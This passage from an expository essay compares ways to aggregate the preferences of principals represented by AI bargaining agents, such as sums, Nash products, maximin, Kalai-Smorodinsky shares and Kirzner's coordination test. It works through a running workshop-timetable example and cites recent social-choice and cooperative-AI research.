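A common fix is to rescale each principal's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 5 then has no effect, because the rescaling undoes it. In the workshop, Ana's utilities run from 0 to 14 and Ben's from -2 to 4. X therefore scores 4/14 for Ana and 6/6 for Ben, a total of 1.29, the highest of any outcome.

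Suppose someone adds an option V to the list, worth 0 to Ana and 12 to Ben. Nobody has proposed it as a serious timetable.

| Outcome | Total without V | Total with V |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| W | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| X | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| Y | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Z | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| V | – | 1.00 |

Adding V to the list moves Y above X, which used to rank higher, although Ana and Ben feel the same about both as before. V widens Ben's range from 6 to 14, so each of his points is worth 1/14 instead of 1/6. The procedure thus violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Hall and colleagues show the same flaw in an example where changing the costs of one option breaks a tie between two others.

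Ana's assistant could exploit this flaw by listing an option Ben would love, which would make all his other gains count for less. Ben's assistant would have a reason to keep such options off the list.

An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for instance by basing them on all physically possible timetables, whether or not anyone suggests them. Hall and colleagues accept departures from independence when a designer deliberately specifies such reference points. But somebody still has to decide whether V counts as possible, and that decision determines whether X ranks above or below Y.

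Giving each person's scale the same range is also an ethical choice. If Ana's livelihood depends on the workshop and Ben uses it for a hobby, rescaling counts the difference between his best and worst timetables as much as the difference between hers.

### Money as the unit

Adding up what people would pay gives more weight to those who can afford to pay more, even though money looks like a natural common unit, especially for agents that buy and sell. Suppose Ana would pay $50 for each point of utility and Ben would pay $10. Z is then worth $700 to Ana and -$20 to Ben, a total of $680, while X totals $240. If Ben becomes richer and would pay $100 per point, Z totals $500 and X totals $600. X now ranks above Z, although Ben's preferences between the timetables haven't changed.

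The result is different if Ana actually pays Ben. At the original rates, moving from X to Z is worth $500 to Ana and costs Ben the equivalent of $60. If she pays him $100 to accept Z, both are better off than under X, and nobody needs to compare their utilities. If she pays nothing, Z still has the higher dollar total, but Ben bears the loss.

Money can be a consistent measure of utility in special cases. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, begin with people for whom an extra dollar adds the same amount of utility whatever else they have. Any difference in a person's utility then has a fixed dollar value. When people's choices change with their wealth, an extra dollar no longer adds a constant amount of utility.

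Prices cause a further difficulty. Economists often measure a household's welfare as the amount of money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines show that adding up these amounts can be misleading. They imagine three households with incomes of 1, 1 and 2, which spend 20%, 50% and 80% of their money on the first of two goods. Both goods currently cost 1. Policy A raises the price of the first good, policy B raises the price of the second, and both bring in the same revenue. With reference prices of 2 and 1, B does less harm. The other two rows below apply the same formula to different reference prices.

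| Reference prices | Total loss under A | Total loss under B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| 1 and 2 | 1.21 | 1.44 | A |

The households, their preferences and the policies are the same in every row. Only the prices used for measurement differ, and nothing in the households' situation makes one set of prices the correct one. The economist Paul Samuelson, whom Caradonna and Raines quote, called adding up such measures a "perversion".

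### Rankings and votes as a substitute

Rankings are easier to collect than utilities, but a voting rule that uses only rankings can select an option whose total utility is below the highest attainable. Distortion measures how large this shortfall can be. It is the highest attainable total divided by the total of the option the rule selects, in the worst case consistent with the rankings. A rule with a distortion of 3 always selects an option with at least a third of the highest total.

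Without limits on people's utilities, distortion can be infinite, because the rankings don't show whether Ben's stakes are a million times Ana's. Researchers therefore often assume that each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. Suppose Ana prefers a morning slot, Ben prefers an evening slot, and the rule chooses the evening. If Ana's utilities are 1 for the morning and 0 for the evening, and Ben's are almost exactly 0.5 for each, the morning would have given a total of 1.5 instead of 0.5, a distortion of 3. Choosing the morning would be just as bad if Ben had the strong preference and Ana were nearly indifferent.

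The problem grows with the number of options. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reports that with m options, the lowest possible distortion for a rule that doesn't use chance grows in proportion to m². Choosing the option with the most first-place rankings achieves this rate, even though it ignores most of the information in the rankings. Rules that use chance do better, but their distortion still grows at least in proportion to the square root of m.

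Much lower bounds are possible if each person's loss from an option behaves like a distance. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between two sites for a workshop, two miles apart. Ben lives at the eastern site. Ana lives halfway between them and breaks the tie in favour of the western one. They would travel three miles in total to the western site but one mile to the eastern. A rule that uses only their opposing rankings might choose the western site, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3. A coin toss between the sites would average two miles, for a distortion of 2.

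Some rules achieve the limit of 3 for any number of sites and voters. Cai, Frank and colleagues prove in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (September 2026) that rules that use chance can achieve a distortion of 2.1248. Earlier researchers had shown that no rule can do better than 2.11264. The new rule draws the winner from a lottery that is an equilibrium of a game in which one player draws options from the lottery, the other names a challenger, and a randomly chosen voter picks a favourite. Cai and colleagues argue that such a guarantee is reassuring even if people's preferences are not literally distances, because it covers every arrangement of distances that fits the rankings. But measuring everyone's losses in miles assumes that a mile matters equally to Ana and Ben. The guarantee does not justify that assumption, because it concerns how well a rule performs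 when information about distances is missing.

Noise in people's answers can also help. Alipour and Goyal assume that the chance of a person ranking one option above another depends on the difference between their utilities, which lie between 0 and 1:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference))

A higher β means less noise. With β at 5, a person ranks the better option higher about 73% of the time if the utilities differ by 0.2, and about 98% of the time if they differ by 0.8. In a large group, how often people give each answer therefore carries some information about how strongly they feel. Alipour and Goyal show that at this β, the Borda and Copeland rules, which compare options in pairs, have a distortion of at most about 5.07, however many options there are.

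Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the same idea to training AI systems on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a single scoring model to everyone's comparisons as if they came from one person. When β is large, this method's distortion is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β if the trained system must stay close to the original. Nash learning, an alternative, looks for answers that hold up against any rival, and its distortion stays at about β/2. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each person makes only one comparison. With β at 5, the exact limit is about 2.53, so even the best method might achieve only 40% of the highest average utility.

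These results also rely on a comparison between people. The model uses the same β for everyone, which amounts to assuming that two people who are equally likely to change their answers have equally strong preferences. This is close to Ng's approach of counting noticeable steps, and the same objection applies, that someone may answer erratically because they are tired or careless, not because little is at stake for them.

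### A common unit defined by transfers

Arrow also worried about where the utilities in summed welfare come from. "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add," he remarked in 1987. Caradonna and Raines try to provide something to add by looking for a change, which they call a transfer, that an evaluator can describe without referring to anyone's preferences and can use as a common measure for everyone. Giving someone an extra dollar is one such change, but many others would do. A transfer of zero must leave things as they are, and a transfer of two units followed by one of three must have the same effect as a transfer of five.

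A transfer is a unit for Ana's utility if adding any amount t always raises her utility by t. Caradonna and Raines call people's utilities interpersonally comparable if the same transfer is a unit for all of them. Choosing a transfer that meets the requirements fixes everyone's utilities, except for each person's zero point.

In the workshop example, a lottery gives each of the five outcomes, including no deal, some chance of happening. One possible transfer moves probability from no deal to X. Moving a full unit of probability would raise Ana's and Ben's utilities by 4 each, so the evaluator divides each person's utilities by 4. If Ben's utilities were five times as large, the same transfer would raise his by 20, and the evaluator would divide his by 20 and reach the same result.

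Caradonna and Raines prove that once people's utilities are comparable in this sense, an evaluator who accepts four conditions must rank outcomes by the plain sum. The evaluator must use only utility differences measured in the common unit, respect independence, prefer every Pareto improvement and treat people anonymously. To see why, suppose a change raises Ana's utility by two units and lowers Ben's by two. Because the zeros are arbitrary, the evaluator can write the utilities as (0, 2) before the change and (2, 0) after it. Written this way, the change only swaps the two numbers, so an evaluator who treats Ana and Ben alike must be indifferent to it. Equal gains and losses therefore cancel out, and only the total matters. A higher total is better because the evaluator prefers Pareto improvements.

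Not every group has a common unit. Caradonna and Raines's test for a given set of smooth utilities amounts to checking whether, from every possible starting point, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate. No choice of utilities can pass if there is a starting point from which no change would please everyone. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a fixed number of hours, and each wants as many as possible. Every gain for one is a loss for the other, so they have no common unit. The lotteries in the workshop pass the test because moving probability from no deal to X always helps both.

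Other groups have several common units. Instead of moving probability from no deal to X, the evaluator could move it from no deal to Y. This also helps both people, raising Ana's utility by 9 and Ben's by only 1. To use this shift as the common unit, the evaluator must divide Ana's numbers by 9 and leave Ben's unchanged.

| Common unit | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from no deal to X | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
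| Probability moved from no deal to Y | 3.33 | 4.44 | 2.00 | -0.44 |

Z has the highest total when gains are measured in the first unit, and X does when they are measured in the second. Ben's gains count for more in the second unit because it takes a larger transfer to give him a point. The evaluator can give Ben's utilities any positive weight relative to Ana's by combining transfers that move probability between outcomes. Caradonna and Raines use this to explain why Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights.

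They also show that some well-known alternatives to Harsanyi's sum amount to different choices of unit. When everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes, rescaling people's utilities to the same range is equivalent to using a transfer of probability from the worst prize to the best as the unit. Ana and Ben cannot use that unit, because her favourite timetable is his least favourite. Using a transfer that takes probability from the worst prize and raises the probabilities of all the others in proportion leads to the Nash product instead.

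Using a common unit can change which of the two tax policies we recommend. Policy B looks better when losses are measured in money at reference prices of 2 and 1, but Caradonna and Raines show that the three households' money figures share no common unit. The households do share another unit, a proportional increase in everything they consume. By that measure, the total loss is 0.65 under policy A and 0.88 under policy B, so A is better. The richest household spends most of its money on the good that A makes more expensive. Its extra spending adds to the money total, while the proportional measure counts a 1% loss of consumption equally for rich and poor.

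Caradonna and Raines show when an evaluator can consistently treat people's utilities as amounts of the same thing. They do not claim to measure how happy anyone is, and Robbins could still ask why equal amounts should matter equally. They say that when several units qualify, the evaluator needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose one. For Ana and Ben, choosing between the two units in the table means choosing between Z and X.

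## Products and minimums instead of sums

Some aggregative criteria combine the principals' utilities without adding them. One multiplies the principals' gains, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. Another uses only the utility of the worst-off principal, and a third measures how close each principal comes to the best result they could have had.

### The Nash product

The Nash product multiplies the principals' gains over the default outcome:

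N(s) = [u₁(s) − d₁] × [u₂(s) − d₂] × … × [uₙ(s) − dₙ]

Here d₁ is the first principal's utility if there is no deal, d₂ is the second's, and so on. In the workshop both are 0, so the score is Ana's utility times Ben's.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Product | Product with Ben × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 3 | 3 | 9 | 45 |
| X | 4 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | 45 |
| Z | 14 | -2 | excluded | excluded |

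The rule applies only to outcomes that leave nobody below the default, which excludes Z. Without this restriction, two losses would multiply to a positive score. X wins by 16 to 9. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 5 multiplies every product by 5, so X still wins. The evaluator needs to know the default and the differences between each person's own utilities, but not how Ana's points compare with Ben's.

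The product rule compares proportions. Moving from X to Y multiplies Ana's gain by 2.25 and Ben's by 0.25, which multiplies the product by about 0.56, so the rule ranks Y below X. The proportions are the same in any unit. But the evaluator is trading Ana's gain against Ben's loss, on the principle that doubling one person's gain makes up for halving another's. Ana could reasonably ask why she should accept that principle.

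Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) show in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that when utilities are not comparable, only the ratios of Nash products are meaningful. X's Nash product is 1.78 times Y's in both columns of the table, but the difference between them is 7 in one column and 35 in the other, so a developer who reports that a new agent raised the Nash product by 7 gives readers very little information.

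The mathematician John Nash derived the rule for two people in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) from a few general assumptions. He assumed that they can agree on a lottery between outcomes. The solution must be efficient, must not depend on the units or zeros of their utilities, and must give them equal gains if their positions are interchangeable. Removing options they would not have chosen must not change the solution.

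We can see how this leads to a product by leaving Z off the list. The lottery with the highest product of expected gains then gives X a chance of 11/15 and Y a chance of 4/15. Ana expects 5.33 and Ben 3.20, for a product of 17.07. If we rescale each person's units so that these gains both equal 1, X is worth 0.75 to Ana and 1.25 to Ben, and Y is worth 1.69 to Ana and 0.31 to Ben. Both pairs add up to 2, and no available lottery adds up to more. In a larger problem where Ana and Ben could have any pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less, their positions would be interchangeable, so the solution would be 1 each. The actual problem has fewer options but still includes that one, so it must have the same solution.

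In these units, a point of Ben's counts 5/3 as much as a point of Ana's, which is the weight at which X and Y tie in Harsanyi's weighted sum. The Nash product thus behaves like a sum whose weights come from the default and the available options instead of from the evaluator. It also departs from Harsanyi's assumption that the evaluator ranks gambles by expected utility, because it ranks the lottery above both X and Y.

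When principals have different entitlements, Hall and colleagues let the designer raise each gain to a power, which might reflect ownership shares or the number of people an agent represents. If Ana owns two thirds of the workshop and her gain is squared, Y beats X by 81 to 64. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues use such powers to divide irrigation water among farmers with different water rights. Nobody can reliably compare what a litre is worth to each farmer, but the ranking doesn't depend on it. If the default is no water, each farmer's benefit per litre only multiplies the product by a constant. The best division is then proportional to the water rights, which is how many irrigation systems already divide water.

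### The worst-off principal

The maximin rule scores an outcome by the lowest utility that any principal gets:

M(s) = the smallest of u₁(s), u₂(s), …, uₙ(s)

X scores 4, W scores 3, Y scores 1 and Z scores -2, so X wins again. But this result depends on comparing levels of welfare between people. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 5 gives Ana 9 and Ben 5 under Y, and Ana 4 and Ben 20 under X, so Y wins with a lowest utility of 5 against 4. Adding 10 to each of Ben's original utilities also makes Y win, although it doesn't change the ranking by sums.

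If these changes only describe Ben's preferences on a different scale, the verdict has changed for no good reason. If they record that Ben is better off than the evaluator thought, the new verdict is the one maximin is meant to give, because Ana is then the worse-off person under X and she prefers Y. A variant called the egalitarian rule applies the minimum to gains over the default, so its verdict doesn't depend on the zeros of the scales, but it still depends on their units.

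Maximin can also ignore benefits that go to everyone except the worst-off person. An option worth 400 to Ana and 4 to Ben scores the same as X, even though it is a Pareto improvement on X. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the next-worst-off person's outcomes, but the rule would still choose X over an option worth 400 to Ana and 3.9 to Ben.

### Shares of the best attainable gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of axioms for two people and showed that only one solution satisfies them. It divides each person's gain by the largest gain that person could have had:

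K(s) = the smallest of [uᵢ(s) − dᵢ] / [bᵢ − dᵢ]

Here bᵢ is the best utility available to principal i. If lotteries are allowed, the rule gives both principals the same share of their best gain and makes that share as large as possible. If they must choose from a fixed list, an evaluator can pick the option that makes the smaller of the two shares as large as possible.

With Z removed, Ana's best is 9 and Ben's is 4. X gives Ana 4/9 of her best gain and Ben all of his, so its score is 0.44. W scores 0.33 and Y 0.25, so X wins. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 5 has no effect, as with rescaling everyone to the same range. The evaluator doesn't need to compare Ana's and Ben's scales beforehand, though the rule treats equal shares of their best gains as equivalent.

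All three of these rules choose X from the list, but they differ once lotteries between X and Y are possible.

| Rule | Chance of Y | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Nash product | 27% | 5.33 | 3.20 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 43% | 6.13 | 2.72 |
| Summed welfare | 100% | 9.00 | 1.00 |

The argument for the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule over the Nash product is that, under the Nash product, improving one of a person's options can leave him worse off. Suppose Ben gets a locker that makes Y worth 3 to him instead of 1. The Nash product now selects Y for certain, with a score of 27, and Ben gets 3 instead of the 3.20 he expected before. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, his expected utility rises from 2.72 to 3.31.

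The drawback of this rule is that options nobody chooses can affect the result. If Z counts as Ana's best outcome, at 14, the chance of Y rises from 43% to 65% and Ben's expected utility falls to 2.06. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes a principle that would prevent this. Under that principle, options that leave someone below the default should not affect the solution, because people could not reach them by voluntary agreement.

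With three or more principals, requiring equal shares can leave gains unused when one person's share cannot rise further. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) modifies the rule to raise the lowest share as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

### A price of anarchy that survives rescaling

The usual price of anarchy is the best attainable total utility divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, so it depends on the units of each player's utility. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) give a small game in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises this ratio from 3/2 to 13/8. Their figures fit the following prisoner's dilemma, in which both players defect at the equilibrium.

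| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Product | First player × 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 9, 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Only the first defects | 4, 1 | 5 | 4 | 12, 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Only the second defects | 1, 4 | 5 | 4 | 3, 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 6, 2 | 8 | 12 |

The equilibrium stays the same because each player compares only their own payoffs, and tripling all of a player's payoffs doesn't change which is larger. But the outcome with the highest sum changes from mutual cooperation to the one where the first player exploits the second, so a designer who used the sum as a target would now steer the players towards exploitation.

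The version based on the Nash product is 9/4 before the tripling and 27/12 after it, which is the same number. Tripling one player's gains triples the product for every outcome, so the factor of 3 cancels in the ratio. The same happens with any positive factor and any number of players.

This requires a baseline that everyone finds worse than every other outcome, so that all the gains are positive. The workshop fails this requirement because of Z. If Z is removed and both assistants must submit the same timetable, the worst equilibria are W and Y. Each has a product of 9, so the ratio is 16/9. If no deal were also an equilibrium, the worst product would be zero and the ratio would be infinite.

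Measuring gains from a baseline also removes constants that the agents' choices don't affect. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drivers who must all use the same access road before choosing a route. Suppose the average journey from there takes 12 minutes at the equilibrium and 10 at best, a ratio of 1.2. If the model also includes 30 minutes on the access road, the ratio falls to 42/40, or 1.05, although the drivers choose between the same routes and waste the same two minutes.

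The 2025 paper also places the sum, the Nash product and the minimum in one family of scores. When every gain is positive, the score adds up the following quantity for each principal:

gain^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

The number ρ measures the evaluator's aversion to inequality. A value of 0 gives the sum. At 1, the logarithm of the gain replaces the formula, and outcomes are ranked as they are by the Nash product. As ρ grows without limit, the score approaches the smallest gain. With Z excluded, Y wins if ρ is below 1/2 and X wins if it is above. At 1/2 they tie, because the square roots of the gains add up to 4 for both (2 + 2 for X and 3 + 1 for Y). Changing Ben's unit can alter the ranking at any value of ρ except 1. Shilov, He and colleagues applied these measures to a model of Zurich's road network and found that the same tolls could look much more or less efficient depending on which comparisons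 they assumed.

Product-based measures can also support guarantees. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani study games in which each agent picks one resource, such as a server, and gets less from it as its load grows. If the payoff falls no faster than in inverse proportion to the load, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best weighted geometric mean of the agents' gains. The guarantee also holds in the long run for agents that learn from experience until no single fixed action would have served them better.

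### When the default moves

The Nash product depends on the default, but not on units. Suppose Ana finds a bench elsewhere that is worth 2 to her, while a storage fee makes having no deal worth -1 to Ben. Their utilities for the four timetables stay the same.

| Outcome | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Z | 12 | -1 | excluded |

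Y now beats X by 14 to 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also switches to Y, whose smaller share is 0.40, compared with 0.29 for X. The ranking by summed welfare does not change, and maximin applied to utility levels still picks X.

Either change alone, if somewhat larger, would make Y the option with the highest product. Ana's default would have to rise above 7/3, or Ben's would have to fall below -7/5. Ana's assistant therefore has a reason to find her a better alternative, exaggerate the one she has, or make Ben's worse.

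Designers can often choose among several defaults. Shilov, He and colleagues list the status quo, an outside option, a minimum level of service and a baseline allocation. In a traffic example, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues use the congestion that drivers would create without any control, because drivers would face it if negotiations over a new policy failed. Drivers who fare well under the present congestion therefore start from a stronger position, whether or not that is fair.

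### Agents that pursue different welfare functions

A developer may build one of these rules into a bargaining agent as its standard of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when two developers choose different rules and train their agents separately. In its simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. B gives the highest sum, S gives the highest minimum, and a coin toss between the two outcomes gives the highest Nash product of expected payoffs. If one agent is committed to B and the other to S, both get nothing, although each is following a defensible rule.

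They also built a harder game on a grid. Two players can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and these coins favour one player. Each player can also collect certain coins alone. Always collecting the shared coins gives the highest sum. A rule that penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player take some coins alone.

One kind of agent learned to maximise a given welfare function together with its partner and to punish a partner that defected. Stastny and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs and scored each pair from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best possible result, using whichever of the two welfare functions gave the higher score. The average scores in the grid game were as follows.

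| First agent's rule | Second: sum | Second: inequality-averse | Second: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatched pairing fell to 0.12 while the reverse pairing reached 0.92, probably because the roles in the game are unequal. A disadvantaged agent that takes coins alone to reduce inequality can look like a defector to a partner that maximises only the sum, and Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing such behaviour. If the advantaged agent is the one that dislikes inequality, it offers a concession that its partner does not use. Disagreement about fairness is therefore most damaging when each agent, following its own rule, demands more for its side than the other's rule allows.

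The proposed remedy was the "either" agent, which has a set of acceptable welfare functions. When its partner departs from the expected behaviour, it first checks whether the partner is following another function in the set. If so, it picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that none of the functions explains. Making the second agent flexible raised the failing pair's score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. Two agents that both maximised the sum scored 0.82, but the score fell slightly, to 0.69, when the second would accept either function.

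A flexible agent is also easy to exploit. If it accepts both rules and its partner accepts only one, they will use the partner's. In the game with B and S, a developer whose agent benefits from S can exclude B from its set and wait for the other side to accept S. If both developers do this, the agents again get nothing. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can avoid this tradeoff entirely, since an agent that cooperates more readily with partners following other rules gives those partners less reason to compromise.

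The experiments used small games, and the agents that followed explicit welfare functions knew each other's payoffs exactly. The agents could not discuss which rule to use. Stastny and colleagues suggested training future agents to deliberate together about that choice, for example by debating the axioms behind each rule.

### Agreeing on a rule in advance

Principals could try to settle on a welfare function before their agents meet. This is sometimes easy. If the possible payoffs are 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, every impartial rule permits a fair coin toss, and none that also respects efficiency favours either person. Such rules can also exclude some unreasonable demands. Stastny and colleagues consider a game with two efficient equilibria, with payoffs of 15 and 10 or 1 and 11. The second player prefers the latter, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher.

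In the workshop, however, Ana and Ben already know which rule suits them. In the table of lotteries, Ana does best under the sum, then the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, then the Nash product, and worst under maximin. Ben's order is the reverse. Each could defend their preferred rule with respectable axioms, so negotiating over the rule would repeat the negotiation over the timetable.

Ana and Ben are more likely to agree if they do not know which side of future disputes they will be on. Suppose they expect many disputes like this one, and each will be in Ana's position half the time. A rule that always picks X gives each of them 4 per dispute on average, while one that always picks Z gives each of them 6. Both should prefer the second rule in advance, and neither needs to compare utilities with the other. But the agreement has to be binding, because whoever is in Ben's position in a given dispute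 would gain by refusing Z. Both must also expect to gain from the agreement. If Ben expects to be in Ana's position less than 3/8 of the time, he does better with X.

Agents that agree on the welfare function can still fail to coordinate. For example, two agents may both want to alternate between B and S, but if one starts with B and the other with S, their choices will never match. In the bargaining games, Stastny and colleagues found some loss of cooperation even between separately trained agents with the same welfare function. Principals who want to rely on such an agreement therefore also need to settle how their agents will carry it out and what default the agents will assume.

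## Plan coordination as a criterion: Hayek, Kirzner and their critics

The sum, the product and the minimum all require the evaluator to already have a table of utilities. Friedrich Hayek thought this assumes away the hardest part of the problem, because in a real economy each person knows only a small part of what the table would contain, and nobody knows the whole. Hayek and Israel Kirzner, both economists of the Austrian school, were more interested in how people with such partial knowledge fit their plans together.

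### Compatible plans

In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), Hayek asked what it could mean for a society to be in equilibrium. One person's actions are in equilibrium if they all belong to a single plan. A society contains many plans, so he defined it as being in equilibrium when those plans are compatible. The actions each person counts on from others must be ones those people intend to take, and all the plans must be based on the same expectations about outside events.

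One of his examples was housebuilding, where brickmakers, plumbers and future buyers all prepare separately. Suppose the brickmakers have prepared for 100 houses and the buyers have saved enough for 60. All of them may have planned sensibly with the information they had, but some will be unable to carry out their plans. If everyone has prepared for 60 houses, the plans are compatible, and an observer can establish this without knowing how much anyone benefits.

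An equilibrium in game theory is a similar state, but game theorists often assume that players have correct expectations about one another. Hayek wanted to know how people come to form such expectations. He thought any tendency towards equilibrium was a fact about how people learn, and that the logic of consistent choice could not establish it.

### Many scales of ends

Hayek later contrasted organisations with markets. In a household, a firm or an army, someone ranks the goals and directs resources to match. A market connects many people and organisations, each with its own ranking, and has no ranking of its own. He called the market order a "catallaxy" because the word "economy" suggests a household with one manager.

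Kirzner (1963), in *Efficiency, Coordination, and the Market Economy*, explains that efficiency for one person means using resources consistently with that person's ranking of goals. Somebody who wants A more than B, and cannot afford both, wastes resources by spending them on B, though the same spending could be efficient for a person with a different ranking. Society "has no single mind" that could rank everyone's goals together, so its spending cannot be wasteful in this sense.

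On this view, the total of 12 for timetable Z doesn't refer to anything. Ana's 14 represents how well Z serves her purposes, and Ben's -2 represents how badly it serves his, but no third party made up of Ana and Ben has purposes that Z serves to the degree of 12. This objection goes further than Robbins's. A brain scanner that could compare Ana's satisfaction with Ben's would remove Robbins's difficulty, but the total would still not measure anyone's success in getting what they wanted.

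Harsanyi's defenders can answer that his evaluator ranks outcomes on the evaluator's own scale and doesn't need society to have one. A platform that prefers Z because of its total is making no logical mistake. But if Hayek and Kirzner are right, the platform cannot present that preference as a neutral finding about how well Ana and Ben have done together.

Kirzner still wanted to judge whether one social system was more efficient than another. He defined a system's efficiency as how well it lets its members achieve their own different goals. This depends on coordination, because people gain from specialising only if others specialise in different things. A town where everyone bakes bread is worse off than one where nobody specialises. Members need some way to decide which goods to produce, which methods to use and how to reward contributors.

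In a market, prices settle all of these. If Mr Smith wants a coat and Mrs Jones wants a dress, producers give priority to whichever garment will sell for more relative to its cost. A supplier who can either pipe drinking water from the mountains or extract it from the sea will choose the cheaper method. Because the prices of pipes, labour and fuel reflect how much other producers want them, the cheaper method also tends to take the least from the rest of production. Kirzner claims only that people take part because they prefer this arrangement to their alternatives. He does not claim that Mr Smith's want is more important if he pays more, and he denies that such priorities have any special ethical merit.

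### Kirzner's test

In 1998 Kirzner turned this idea into an explicit criterion of economic goodness. The evaluator needs to know only each party's own ranking of the outcomes and starting position.

In the workshop, Ana and Ben start with no deal, and each is free to refuse any timetable. Ana's ranking, from best to worst, is Z, Y, X, W and no deal. Ben's is X, W, Y, no deal and Z. The evaluator looks for a deal that both Ana and Ben would have preferred to the outcome their assistants reached. If the assistants settled on W, for example, both would have preferred X. The verdict would be the same with any other numbers that preserve the two rankings.

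The plans also have to fit together in practice. Suppose the assistants agree on X, but Ana's assistant records the start date as Monday and Ben's records it as the following Monday. They can find no better timetable, yet Ana will turn up to a workshop full of Ben's equipment. Each person's plan depends on something the other doesn't intend to do, which is the kind of incompatibility Hayek described.

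Kirzner also proposed a variant that judges events and policies by their effect on the process of finding better-coordinated states. This can give a different verdict from judging the state itself. Suppose one platform allows each assistant a single, final proposal, and Ana's and Ben's assistants happen to arrive at X. A rival platform lets assistants keep proposing changes, and its assistants are currently at W. The first platform has the better-coordinated state today. But when Ana changes jobs and X no longer suits her, only the second platform has a way to correct the timetable.

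Profit drives the correction in a market. Suppose a lathe sells for $300 in one town while somebody in the next town would pay $500 for it. The owner and the buyer are missing a deal because neither knows about the other. Anyone who notices the gap can buy the lathe and resell it for $400, leaving all three better off. Kirzner calls the capacity to notice such gaps "alertness" and the person who acts on it an entrepreneur. As more people notice the gap, the two prices move closer together and the profit shrinks.

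In *Corridors, Coordination, and the Entrepreneurial Theory of the Market Process*, Boettke and D'Amico (2010) credit Kirzner with filling a gap that Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1959. In the standard model of competition, everyone takes prices as given, so nobody is left to change them when supply and demand don't match. In Kirzner's theory, entrepreneurs change them.

The account doesn't show that people discover more in free markets than under other systems. In the online forum Liberty Matters (2017), the economist Peter Klein objects that people also make discoveries under socialism and in mixed economies, and that Kirzner never shows why discovery should work better under economic freedom. The process version of the test has the same gap when applied to platforms. The second platform permits corrections, which is a reason to expect more of them, but the evaluator would still have to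 check whether its assistants find them.

### How the test differs from Pareto efficiency

An outcome in which nobody has overlooked a mutually beneficial deal sounds Pareto-efficient. In the workshop, W fails both tests and X passes both. The tests differ because Kirzner is concerned with ignorance.

A standard analysis of efficiency starts from a list of possible outcomes and everyone's preferences among them. Kirzner (1992), in *The meaning of market process*, observes that if the participants also knew all this, there would be nothing left to explain, because perfect knowledge already implies coordination. He places the economist G. L. S. Shackle at the other extreme, for thinking the future so uncertain that no market process could systematically reduce people's ignorance of one another's plans. Kirzner's own position is in the middle. He holds that there are always gaps in what people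 know, but that alert people tend to close them as long as tastes, resources and technology don't change too fast.

Suppose that a partition would let Ana and Ben both use the workshop at any hour. After its cost, it would be worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, but neither assistant has thought of it. X is Pareto-efficient among the five listed outcomes, but both principals would prefer the partition. An evaluator who works from the list will overlook it too.

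Kirzner thought that evaluators could apply his criterion objectively. This is much more plausible for verdicts of failure than for verdicts of success. An evaluator who finds the partition has proved that the assistants missed something, but an evaluator who finds nothing may be as ignorant as the assistants, so that result is weak evidence of success.

The reason a gain goes unused also matters. If Ana and Ben both know about X, but the burden of renegotiating would outweigh the one point each would gain, they have overlooked nothing. An efficiency analysis that ignores this burden would still count W as a failure.

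### Always or usually

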